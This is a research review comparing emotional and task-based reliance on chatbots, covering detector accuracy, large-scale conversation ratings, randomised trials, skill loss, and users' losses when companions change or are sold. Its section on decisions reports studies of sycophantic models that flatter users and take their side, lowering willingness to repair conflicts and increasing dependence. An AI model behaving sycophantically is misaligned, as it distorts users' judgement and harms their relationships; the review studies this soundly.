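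The detector's actual precision in the test was 1.000 and its recall 0.871, which also gives an F1 of 0.931. It raised no false alarms, so the 27% is not an estimate of how it would perform. The calculation shows how widely performance can vary at the same F1 score when the behaviour is rare. Even a test with no false alarms leaves precision uncertain. For example, no false alarms in 300 messages is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 1%, and at that rate only about 38% of this detector's flags would be right.

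The calculation also assumes that the detector makes mistakes as often on ordinary messages as on the test messages. It may not, because the team deliberately made the test hard. Half of the test messages without deference showed another behaviour on the list that is easy to confuse with it, such as trust or disclosure. In the full transcripts, only about 9% of messages without deference do. If all the false alarms in the example came from these difficult messages, precision would be about 67% instead of 27%. On the other hand, deference is probably much rarer on a general-purpose assistant than among people who donate their companion chats. If it were ten times rarer, precision would be below 4% at the 1.7% false-alarm rate.

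The best detector of emotional dependence did raise false alarms in the test, where its precision was 0.793 and its recall 0.775. The same calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 5% and, in the full transcripts, 138 correct flags and 635 wrong ones, or 18% precision. If all the errors were in the difficult messages, precision would rise to 56%. Even then, nearly half the people a company approached after a single flag would have been flagged by mistake.

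A company can estimate how many of its flags are correct by having people check a random sample of flagged messages from its own product. Looking for repeated flags also helps, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring patterns in proportion to their seriousness. But repeated flags are weaker evidence than they seem, because a detector that misreads one user's dry humour will keep misreading it.

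### Rating 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, too many for people to read. A small model discarded those with no apparent relevance, and a larger model rated the remaining 110,000 or so. The larger model's instructions for rating attachment and dependency are useful to an assessor mainly for what they exclude.

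| | Attachment | Reliance and dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Central question | How does the user regard the AI itself? | What happens when the AI is unavailable? |
| Example of a severe case | A user who can no longer tell their own thoughts from the AI's | A user who asks whether to get up, what to wear and what to eat |
| Does not count | Disclosing trauma or other private matters; enjoying the AI's intellect; feeling understood once; deferring to it as an expert | Long or frequent conversations; use across many areas of life; affection; asking for reassurance about decisions |

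These exclusions keep heavy use from being mistaken for dependence, and intimacy for attachment. But the two scales don't correspond to functional and socio-emotional reliance. The reliance scale covers both kinds. One example of mild reliance is a medical student who finds it odd to revise without the AI, and one example of moderate reliance is a user who can calm down only by talking to it. The attachment scale measures the user's bond with the AI. When the team grouped the conversations by theme, compulsive requests for reassurance appeared under both reliance and attachment.

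At least 3,850 conversations showed moderate or severe reliance and at least 4,150 showed moderate or severe attachment, each roughly a quarter of a percent of the sample or more. Most heavily reliant users had some human support, and the AI filled the gaps. About a quarter had no human support left or had rejected what was available. Among attached users, the AI's most common role was substitute therapist, ahead of romantic partner.

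It is harder to say how far the ratings can be trusted. The larger model gave the same rating as a human in 74% of 350 comparisons and was within one level in 96%. The second figure is easy to reach on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The 350 comparisons also came from only 50 conversations, which the team chose to include many severe cases. As with the detectors, accuracy on such a set doesn't establish precision where severe cases are rare. The small model also wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger one would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

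### Where the risk was, and what went with harm

The study's main measure was "disempowerment potential", the chance that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The share was under 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

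Some of this gap follows from the definitions, so it doesn't show that functional reliance is safer. The instructions told the model that help with code does not distort a user's actions, because programming doesn't express personal values. Handing in an AI-written science paper didn't count as distortion either, though handing in an AI-written ethics paper did. A programmer who can no longer work without Claude could therefore be left out of the 1% figure. The domain rates show where people hand over personal judgements. They don't measure reliance or attachment, and they can't be used to compare the harms of the two kinds of reliance.

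Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, they found a user adopting a distorted belief, usually with no regret. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, all four features the team had rated were associated with signs of actual harm: attachment, reliance, vulnerability, and "authority projection" (explicitly placing the AI's judgement above one's own). Authority projection and attachment had the strongest associations.

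This result doesn't clearly rank the two kinds of reliance. Attachment is socio-emotional, but authority projection, which most often meant treating the AI as an expert or mentor, is closer to deference. The result may also partly reflect which users report harm to the chatbot. The researchers could detect harm only when a user expressed it in the same conversation, and people who love or revere a chatbot are more likely to tell it that it opened their eyes or made them do something stupid. A user who regards Claude as a tool would probably leave without mentioning the harm.

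User ratings don't help identify the problem. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, except when the user had already acted on the AI's words and regretted it. In the same data, the rate of risky conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable, whether they had become more willing to disclose their vulnerability, or whether different users were leaving ratings. A company that tracks changes in its own logs will have to distinguish between the same explanations.

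### Choosing a scheme, and its cost in privacy

The two schemes would rate the three companion app users differently. The Taxonomy of Relational Risks would apply dozens of labels to Ben's evening conversations because he confides in the chatbot and calls it a friend. The Claude scales would give him mild attachment and no dependency, which seems right for someone whose friendships are intact. The taxonomy would label Ana's conversations only when the decision she handed over was an emotional one. The Claude scheme would identify her reliance better, because its scale for delegated actions covers personal messages and life decisions, and "uneasy without it" meets its description of mild reliance. Both schemes would have difficulty with Chi. The taxonomy would record disclosure and comfort-seeking, much as it does for Ben, and the Claude scales would rate Chi highly only if Chi wrote something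 like "I have no one else".

For a companion product, the Claude scales are the better starting point for judging whether a user is dependent, because they cover being without the AI. The taxonomy is better for describing the kind of relationship the user has, and any assessment should include some of its rarer labels. As published, neither can track how a person's reliance changes over time. Sharma and colleagues rated conversations one at a time. Nguyen's team had whole histories for some users, but among the 63 people whose files had usable dates, the median history covered about a tenth of a day.

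Both approaches intrude on people, in different ways. The taxonomy required five researchers to read intimate conversations in full. The donors had agreed to this, but the spouses, parents and friends they wrote about had not. In the Claude study, models rated the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones, so the researchers did not read the raw text and saw descriptions of behaviour instead of individuals. This reduced accuracy, because the summaries did not always match the conversations behind them. The study also covered over a million conversations whose authors had not volunteered to take part.

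Finding dependence in logs requires tracking the same person over months, which neither team did at scale. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such monitoring could become surveillance, particularly if a company stores the results as a profile of each user or uses them to increase engagement. Companies would have a reason to do this, since a list of people who can't do without the product would be useful for marketing.

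A pilot with volunteers avoids most of these problems. Marlow's maker could ask a few hundred adult students for permission to analyse three months of their conversations. It could then pair each log with the student's survey answers about losing access and failing to cut down, and delete the logs once it had the counts. The volunteers would not be typical, but if the students who refused to share their logs also answered the survey, the company could at least see how the two groups differed.

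## Testing whether emotional use leads to more dependence than task use

A pilot could show Marlow's maker which students would find it hardest to do without the planner, but not whether confiding in Marlow had made them dependent, because students who confide in a planner may have been different to begin with. A proper test would randomly assign some people to use a chatbot for comfort and others to use it for work they needed done, follow both groups for months, and then take the chatbot away. No study so far has done all of that. Two large trials assigned people emotional or unemotional topics, a smaller one compared a companion app with word games, and several surveys followed people who chose how to use a chatbot.

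### Assigning people a topic

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. The personal group got daily prompts such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, the non-personal group got prompts such as how historical events had shaped modern technology, and the open-ended group talked about whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

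The first version of the paper, from March 2025, found mixed results for task use. With daily time held constant, people in the personal group ended up slightly lonelier than those in the open-ended group (a coefficient of 0.03), but less emotionally dependent (−0.06) and with less problematic use (−0.03). These differences faded among people who talked for longer each day, and among heavy users the non-personal group looked worse. Longer daily use was associated with more emotional dependence overall, and this link was stronger in the non-personal group than in the open-ended one (by 0.05). Longer use was also associated with seeing less of other people, though less so in the non-personal group.

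The earlier results do not show that task use is riskier than emotional use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a later version of the paper, reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions. Both versions used data from the same 981 people, so the earlier differences evidently depended on how the team analysed the data. Those differences were also tiny, on scales that run up to 4 or 5.

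Another problem with the result for heavy users is that participants could use their accounts freely outside the daily task, according to OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The label "non-personal" therefore describes the five-minute task but may not describe the rest of a heavy user's conversations. Someone who discussed steam engines for the task and then a divorce for twenty minutes would count as a heavy user in the non-personal group.

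Two other features of the study could have hidden a real effect. The team first measured emotional dependence at the end of the first week, so any difference the topics produced during that week became part of the baseline. Also, only 981 of the 2,539 people the team recruited finished the study. If the people who left were those who had grown tired of their topic, the remaining groups would be more alike than the original ones.

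A larger trial did find that the topic mattered. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About half, chosen at random, discussed personal matters such as health, career and relationships, and the rest debated UK policy. Only around one in ten dropped out.

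On 100-point scales, the emotional group scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, 6.7 points higher on comfort with sharing personal thoughts, and 3.5 points higher on feeling understood. The gap in reliance widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. At the end, the emotional group was also 7.5 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

The reliance result is weaker than it looks because it rests on two statements, one about wishing to talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice that week. Someone who has spent the week debating housing policy has had little advice to act on, so part of the gap may come from the topic rather than a greater need for the model. The team reports no similar effect of topic on its core measure of attachment, sadness when the week's conversations ended.

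To measure dependence more directly, Kirk and colleagues looked at how each person's feelings changed over the month. They counted a person as showing signs of dependency if they liked the model less over time but became sadder about the conversations ending. Overall, 23% of participants did. The rate was about 25% in the emotional group and 21% in the political group, or one extra case for every 23 people. The measure is crude because any fall in liking combined with any rise in sadness was enough. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access to the model, and feeling a little sad about that is not a disorder.

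The emotional group finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than the political group. The difference was 0.06 of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Participants who had talked to the model only once ended up about as well as the emotional group and worse than the political group, so emotional conversations may have neither helped nor harmed people. The comparison with single-session participants is less reliable because the team did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of them.

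Neither trial tested functional reliance. People in the comparison groups discussed history or argued about policy because a researcher had asked them to, which has little in common with Ana handing over her decisions. The trials can show whether emotional conversation creates more attachment than impersonal conversation, and Kirk's results suggest that it creates slightly more.

### Warm models and companion apps

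Kirk and colleagues also varied the model's behavior, whatever the topic. They used a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity, to make it sound either warmer and more eager for a relationship or cooler and more formal. People who talked to the warmer versions were 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, but their emotional and social health was no better or worse.

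The warmer versions raised the share of people with the dependency pattern by about as much as emotional topics did. Roughly 27% of people who had both a warm model and emotional conversations showed the pattern, compared with 18% of people who had neither, or one more case for every 11 people. Companion products usually combine warmth with emotional conversation. An assessor who records only what users talk about would therefore miss the risk from warmth, which is about as large as the risk from emotional topics and which the company controls directly.

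Attachment peaked with a moderately warm model and was lower with an effusive one. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the warmth at which attachment peaked, which is another reason not to assume that general-purpose assistants are safe. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, although people noticed the memory.

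*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested Replika, a purpose-built companion. For 21 days, 183 people were randomly assigned to spend ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health, or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and two (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference had disappeared by the end of the trial.

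Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 people from the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey (22%) said they had kept using the chatbot, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) in the word-game group. The researchers conclude that the chatbot was less habit-forming than the games. The results support that conclusion, but they are weak evidence about dependence, because people can keep playing word games without depending on them, and participants may have stopped using Replika because they hadn't chosen it themselves.

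Random assignment removes the differences between people who choose companion apps and people who don't, but it also fills the trial with people who would never have installed one. If Replika creates dependence in one user in twenty, and mainly in those who go looking for it, a trial with 78 people in the chatbot group could easily contain no such person. A trial of this size would also miss an average difference of 0.3 of a standard deviation about half the time. The result is good evidence that three weeks of using a companion app doesn't transform most people's social lives, but much weaker evidence about Ben, who chose the app and kept using it.

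Companions can also do some good in the short term. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments, some of them De Freitas's own, in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than talking to a task-based assistant did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. This is the most direct comparison of companion and task chatbots, although it measured momentary loneliness, not dependence. The relief continued through a week of daily use but did not build up from one session to the next. In another experiment, texting every day with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. Short-term relief is compatible with dependence, because relief that wears off gives people a reason to come back.

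### The year-long link between motives and problematic use

Four weeks may be too short for dependence to develop. Suh and colleagues asked 114 American adults to rate their motives for using AI in August 2024, then asked them about problematic use a year later. All four motives (escape, social contact, entertainment and getting things done) predicted problematic use. For each motive, people one standard deviation above average scored 0.20 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale of problematic use. Getting things done had the smallest coefficient and social contact the largest, but the sample was too small to establish that the four coefficients differed.

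The team's more striking claim is that emotional use accounts for most of the link, even for people with practical motives. The calculation for the practical motive goes like this:

1. People with a stronger practical motive in 2024 reported more emotional use of AI in 2025. The standardised coefficient was 0.41.
2. Among people with equally strong practical motives, those who reported more emotional use had higher problematic-use scores. The coefficient was 0.67.
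3. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about 0.28. The total link between the practical motive and problematic use was about 0.30, so emotional use accounts for some 94% of it.

The 94% is weaker evidence than it seems, because by the same method functional use accounts for 47% of the link and frequency of use for 39%, which brings the total to 180%. A better calculation includes all the candidates at once. In that calculation, emotional use still had by far the largest indirect link (0.25), frequency had a small one (0.05), and the team detected none for functional use.

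The main weakness is that the team asked about emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, with no earlier measurement of either. Emotional use may have led to problematic use, but people who were already losing control of their use may equally have begun turning to AI to feel better about it. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show which came first.

The two measures also overlap. The problematic-use scale includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, and one of the two statements about emotional use is "to manage my feelings", so anyone who agrees with one will probably agree with the other. When the team removed the anxiety item from the outcome, the indirect link through emotional use was still between 0.22 and 0.35, depending on the motive, so the overlap doesn't explain the result. The other statement about emotional use, "to overcome certain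 difficulties", could also describe task use, such as fixing a spreadsheet, but the result held when the team used either statement alone.

The sample is also unusual because 69 of the 114 participants had been instructed, as part of an earlier experiment, to talk to a chatbot about personal struggles and stress. They had just done so for five weeks when they rated their motives in August 2024, so they poorly represent people who came to AI only for tasks. Still, motives measured before that experiment gave a similar pattern, with a somewhat weaker link for the practical motive (0.16).

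That earlier experiment is useful because it randomly assigned people either to emotional use or to carrying on as normal. A year later, the emotional group averaged 1.68 on problematic use and the other group 1.52, a difference that could easily be chance. The groups were small enough that the comparison would probably have missed a true difference of less than about a third of a standard deviation. Still, only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint of the problematic-use scale, so five weeks of assigned emotional use did not lead many people to serious problems. The study is therefore mostly about why some people without a problem score a little higher than others.

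### How often use drifts from tasks to comfort

Suh and colleagues interpret their result as a warning about drift towards emotional use, but they asked about purpose only once, so they could not tell whether anyone's purpose changed. They did ask about motives repeatedly. On average, all four motives weakened in the year after the experiment, including the social and escape motives, while scores on a separate measure of dependence rose slightly, from 6.3 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20. People seem to have become a little more dependent without wanting more comfort from AI.

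OpenAI's platform data come closer to measuring drift, because Phang and colleagues followed individual users for up to three months. They focused on "power users" of ChatGPT's voice mode, who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Automatic classifiers marked each conversation for signs such as seeking support or expressing affection, so nobody had to read it. For each user, the team fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that showed each sign. A rising line meant the person's use was becoming more emotional.

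Emotional use stayed flat or fell over time for most heavy users and rose for a minority. The level of emotional use also varied widely between users. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional use, while some in the top tenth did so in more than half of their conversations.

The rising minority could be people like Chi, but some of the rises are probably noise. The team included anyone with at least 14 days of use, and a line through 14 uneven days will often slope upwards by chance. Some of the falling lines may also be misleading, because people entered the group on a day of exceptional use and may have just returned to normal. Phang and colleagues also had no information about events in users' lives, so they could not tell whether a rising line reflected the chatbot's behaviour or an event such as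 a bereavement.

These users were already heavy users of a voice assistant when the team began following them. If drift from task use to emotional use usually happens in the first few weeks, as curiosity about a new tool turns into habit, the team would have started too late to see it. The Reddit posts about relationships that began with practical work show that drift happens, but the platform data suggest that it is the exception among heavy users. No study has yet measured the share of people who start with tasks and are confiding in the chatbot a year later, which is the figure an assessor would most want.

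### Lonely people and the companions they choose

Surveys tend to find that companion users are lonelier or less happy than other people. De Freitas cites a study of student Replika users in which 90% were lonely, against 53% in comparable student populations. Such a gap could arise because companions make people lonely, because lonely people choose companions, or both.

Suppose that 40 of 100 companion users were lonely before they installed the app, as were 20 of 100 people who use a chatbot only for work. The companion then relieves the loneliness of 10 of its users, and the work chatbot changes nothing. A survey taken afterwards would find 30 lonely people in the companion group and 20 in the work group, so the companion would look harmful even though it had reduced loneliness.

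The MIT and OpenAI trial provides direct evidence that lonelier people use the same product differently. Participants who reported more loneliness before they started went on to have more emotional conversations with ChatGPT. Because they reported it beforehand, their use of the chatbot during the trial can't have caused that loneliness. This kind of selection is probably stronger outside a trial, where people also choose the product.

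The most prominent study of companion users, *The Rise of AI Companions* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), has the same problem. As Suh and colleagues summarise it, using a chatbot for companionship was associated with lower well-being, particularly when people used it intensively or disclosed a great deal. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* points out that disclosure usually has the opposite effect in human relationships. The researchers suspect the difference arises because a chatbot can't confide in return and may respond badly to emotionally difficult conversations. That may be right, but people whose lives are going badly also have more to disclose, and a survey of existing users can't easily separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, people who use companion chatbots intensively or disclose a great deal to them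 are a group worth watching.

Following the same people over time lets researchers check which change comes first. Folk and Dunn (2025), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted a later increase in chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

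The broader measure favours selection, and it deserves more weight because answers to a single question depend more on passing mood. The two results are compatible, though, if companionship use affects how isolated people feel without changing how many friends they have. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. A third factor, such as a move to a new city, could also raise both loneliness and chatbot use. Because the study was about companionship, it can't show whether the same changes would have followed a year of heavy task use.

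For an individual user, an assessor can sometimes do better than these studies by asking what happened first. If Chi's friendships were already failing when the conversations turned from homework to bad days, selection is the better explanation. Taking the app away would then remove a comfort without addressing the cause.

### Purpose compared with amount of use

Companies already know how much each person uses a product, so purpose is worth measuring only if it improves predictions of dependence. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, amount of use was the better predictor. At the end of the four weeks, people who had spent more time with ChatGPT each day were more emotionally dependent (a coefficient of 0.10), reported more problematic use (0.04), were lonelier (0.03) and socialised less (−0.05). Phang and colleagues found that the rise in dependence and the fall in socialising were clearest among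 the heaviest users. The assigned topics had no significant effect in the later analysis.

This comparison is less fair than it seems, because the researchers assigned the topics but let people decide how long to talk. Time could reflect whatever made a person want to keep talking, including dependence that had already begun. Most people also used the chatbot very little. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes. A person's earlier score was a far better predictor than time or topic. Emotional dependence after the first week predicted emotional dependence at the end with a coefficient of 0.76.

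In the survey by Suh and colleagues, people chose both the purpose and the amount of their use, and purpose correlated more strongly with problematic use than amount did. The table gives each measure's correlation with problematic use in August 2025.

| Measure | When people reported it | Correlation with problematic use |
|---|---|---|
| Social motive | 12 months earlier | 0.51 |
| Escape motive | 12 months earlier | 0.43 |
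| Entertainment motive | 12 months earlier | 0.42 |
| Practical motive | 12 months earlier | 0.31 |
| Frequency of use | 14 months earlier | 0.22 |
| Emotional use | Same survey | 0.69 |
| Frequency of use | Same survey | 0.44 |
| Functional use | Same survey | 0.37 |

The earlier measurements are more useful to an assessor, who wants to predict problems. Based on the squared correlations, the social motive accounted for about 26% of the differences between people, the practical motive for 10% and earlier frequency of use for 5%. These figures are rough because the survey included only 114 people. The true correlation could plausibly be from 0.13 to 0.47 for the practical motive and from 0.04 to 0.39 for earlier frequency. The social motive is probably a better warning than frequent use, but the survey doesn't show that the practical motive is.

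Purpose and amount of use are also hard to separate, because people who use AI often tend to use it more for emotional support too. In Kirk's sample, heavy users were about 11 times as likely as others to have used AI for company or emotional support. In Suh's, frequency correlated with emotional use at 0.47 and with functional use at 0.59. A company that flags its heaviest users will therefore catch many emotional users and even more functional users. When Suh and colleagues put purpose and frequency into the same model, each was still somewhat linked to problematic use, so assessing both is more informative than assessing either alone.

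Emotional use predicts dependence modestly better than task use. The strongest figure, 0.69, comes from one survey in which people reported their purpose and their problems at the same time. In two trials, researchers assigned the purpose. Emotional conversation had no significant effect in one trial and produced about four more cases of a mild dependency pattern per hundred people in the other. Its effect on loneliness and well-being over a few weeks was close to zero. These differences matter for a product with millions of users, but they are too small to predict much about any individual user.

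The low ranking of task use is also based on scales that mostly measure feelings, compulsion and time spent. None of these studies tested whether people who had let a chatbot make their decisions for a year could still make them alone, so they offer little reassurance about Ana.

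## What each kind of reliance can cost a user

If the companion app closed, Ana would have to make her own decisions again, perhaps less well than before she installed it, and would need practice. Ben would lose a friend, so he would need advance notice and perhaps a way to take his companion elsewhere. Differences like these could justify separate risk classes, even though a user's purpose is a poor predictor of who becomes dependent.

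### Errors, practice and confidence

People who rely on a chatbot for tasks can accept wrong answers, get out of practice, or lose confidence in their own judgement.

Users accept wrong answers largely because checking takes effort. Nguyen and colleagues point to research on AI-assisted decisions showing that people rely on a system more when its work is harder to check. A user can check a train time in seconds, but someone who asks whether to take a job has to wait months to judge the advice and never learns how the other choice would have gone.

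Practice is easier to study because researchers can give one group a chatbot, take it away, and test everyone without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with American adults, each lasting about 15 minutes. The chatbot, GPT-5, had the solution to every practice problem, so participants could get it just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer, so skipping a problem was a sign of giving up.

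| Task | People analysed | Solved without AI: chatbot group | Solved without AI: control group | Skipped: chatbot group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably inflated. The team dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. That removed 43 of the 163 people working alone, but only six of the 191 who had a chatbot to solve the problems for them, so the group working alone lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the team screened people with an unaided pretest instead. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

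What people asked the chatbot for seemed to affect how well they did later. In the second experiment, the 61% who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the problems, while the 27% who wanted hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This doesn't establish that hints are harmless, because the groups may have differed to begin with. The remaining 12%, who reported not using the chatbot, solved 89%, well above the control group, although neither of these two groups had any help from AI. The non-users were probably better at fractions or more determined, even though the short pretest found no reliable difference. If so, the people who asked for answers may also have been weaker from the start.

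A smaller trial had a similar result. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn something new with or without AI, and that the AI group scored 17% lower on a later test without it. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. Scores were lowest among those who had delegated the work to the AI.

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a trial with 211 participants. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares several of these trials, access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised, unaided test by 0.27 of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The gains were concentrated among people who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access.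 *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that a smaller gain remained a week later. It also notes that students with AI access were more likely to break the rules of the first test, so some of the initial gain may not have been learning.

These results are compatible if AI harms learning mainly when it replaces the work a person would have learned from. That would be a problem for Ana, who asks for decisions rather than help in thinking them through. But the experiments covered short sessions, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards. They show that a chatbot can interfere with practice, but not that an adult who has made decisions for 30 years will forget how.

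The evidence on confidence is weaker. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds changes how long people think a task should take, so their own work feels slow and hard. People who never work alone also don't find out what they are capable of. The higher skip rates fit both ideas, but they measure persistence, not confidence. The best evidence of lost confidence is still self-reported, such as the self-doubt some young adults described in Milton and colleagues' survey.

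People can also misjudge themselves in the other direction. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people did worse on logic puzzles without AI than their earlier results with it suggested. Once the AI was gone, those who had asked it for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though again people had chosen whether to ask. For the same reason, an assessor can't tell from Ana's well-worded messages whether she could still write one herself.

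### When the task is a decision or a message

Users of companion products often ask for help deciding whether to apologise, whether to leave a partner, or what to write to a sister. All three harms can arise here, but errors are harder to notice than in a fractions test, where the correct solution appears on the screen. The companion also has only the user's account of a quarrel.

The most likely error is too much agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared advice on personal conflicts from sycophantic models, which flatter users and take their side, with advice from non-sycophantic models. People who got the sycophantic advice were 28% less willing to repair the conflict in a study with a hypothetical chat and 10% less willing in one with a live chat, which is the better guide to real use. The researchers suggest that sycophantic advice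 may keep people focused on their own point of view because it less often prompts them to consider the other person's.

Users may not want a less sycophantic chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI. By the end, they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Given a choice, most picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because the advice was better.

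Like emotional deference, this harm to a friendship falls between the two kinds of reliance. An assessor who looked for functional harm only in schoolwork and coding would miss it.

It is plausible but unproven that people get worse at making personal decisions or apologising when a chatbot does it for them. The experiments on practice used fractions, reading and code. If the same thing happens with personal decisions, the loss matters more than sailors forgetting how to navigate by the stars, because some decisions come up in the middle of a conversation with another person, when there is no time to consult an app.

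### Losing a companion

Socio-emotional reliance can harm users even when they have done nothing unwise, because a company can suddenly change or withdraw a companion. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) counts this vulnerability among the harmful traits of the products themselves.

Julian De Freitas, a Harvard Business School researcher, and colleagues studied two such changes. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the team classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about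 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These are shares of posts, so they don't show how many users were upset. Unhappy users have more reason to post after an update, and contented ones may have stayed away. The mental health figures are based on word counts, not diagnoses. The comparison between the forums is more informative, because the reaction was stronger on the forum devoted to a companion product.

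People also complain when a favourite app changes its layout, so the team checked whether losing a companion was different. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users predicted how they would feel if they lost their companion, a pet, or a favourite app, brand, car, game character or voice assistant. They didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed about the companion, but they expected to mourn it more than anything else on the list except a pet. Although these were predictions, finding a clear difference in mourning but not in disappointment is good evidence that the loss is more than an inconvenience.

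When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, some users held digital funerals. Lai (2026) summarises Jaime Banks's study of their reactions in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. Banks found that users who thought their companion was portable tried to recreate it on another service, while those who thought it existed only in Soulmate grieved as if it had died.

Withdrawing GPT-4o affected both people who used it for work and people who were fond of it. OpenAI restored the model within days of removing it in August 2025, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work, and that some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

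Lai analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% expressed reliance on it for work, and 6.3% expressed both. So nearly half of the posts about work (93 of 192) also expressed attachment, while fewer than a quarter of the posts about attachment mentioned work. For these users, losing the model often meant losing both a work tool and a companion. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who join a campaign to save a model are unusually fond of it.

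### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. On 2 December it named a buyer for its platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer plans to keep the service running, and that adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the buyer but under-18s' accounts and data will not. The sale still needs the court's approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete it around the end of the month.

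The objections to Character.AI's bankruptcy sale have been about privacy. Forty-two state attorneys general tried to block it, and they count more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). A federal official and many of the states had also asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026).

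For an attached adult, selling a companion product is better than closing it because the companion keeps running, but this is possible only because the buyer also gets everything the user ever told it. Some people would rather lose the companion than have a stranger own their conversations, so a company can't fully protect both the relationship and the user's privacy with one decision for everybody.

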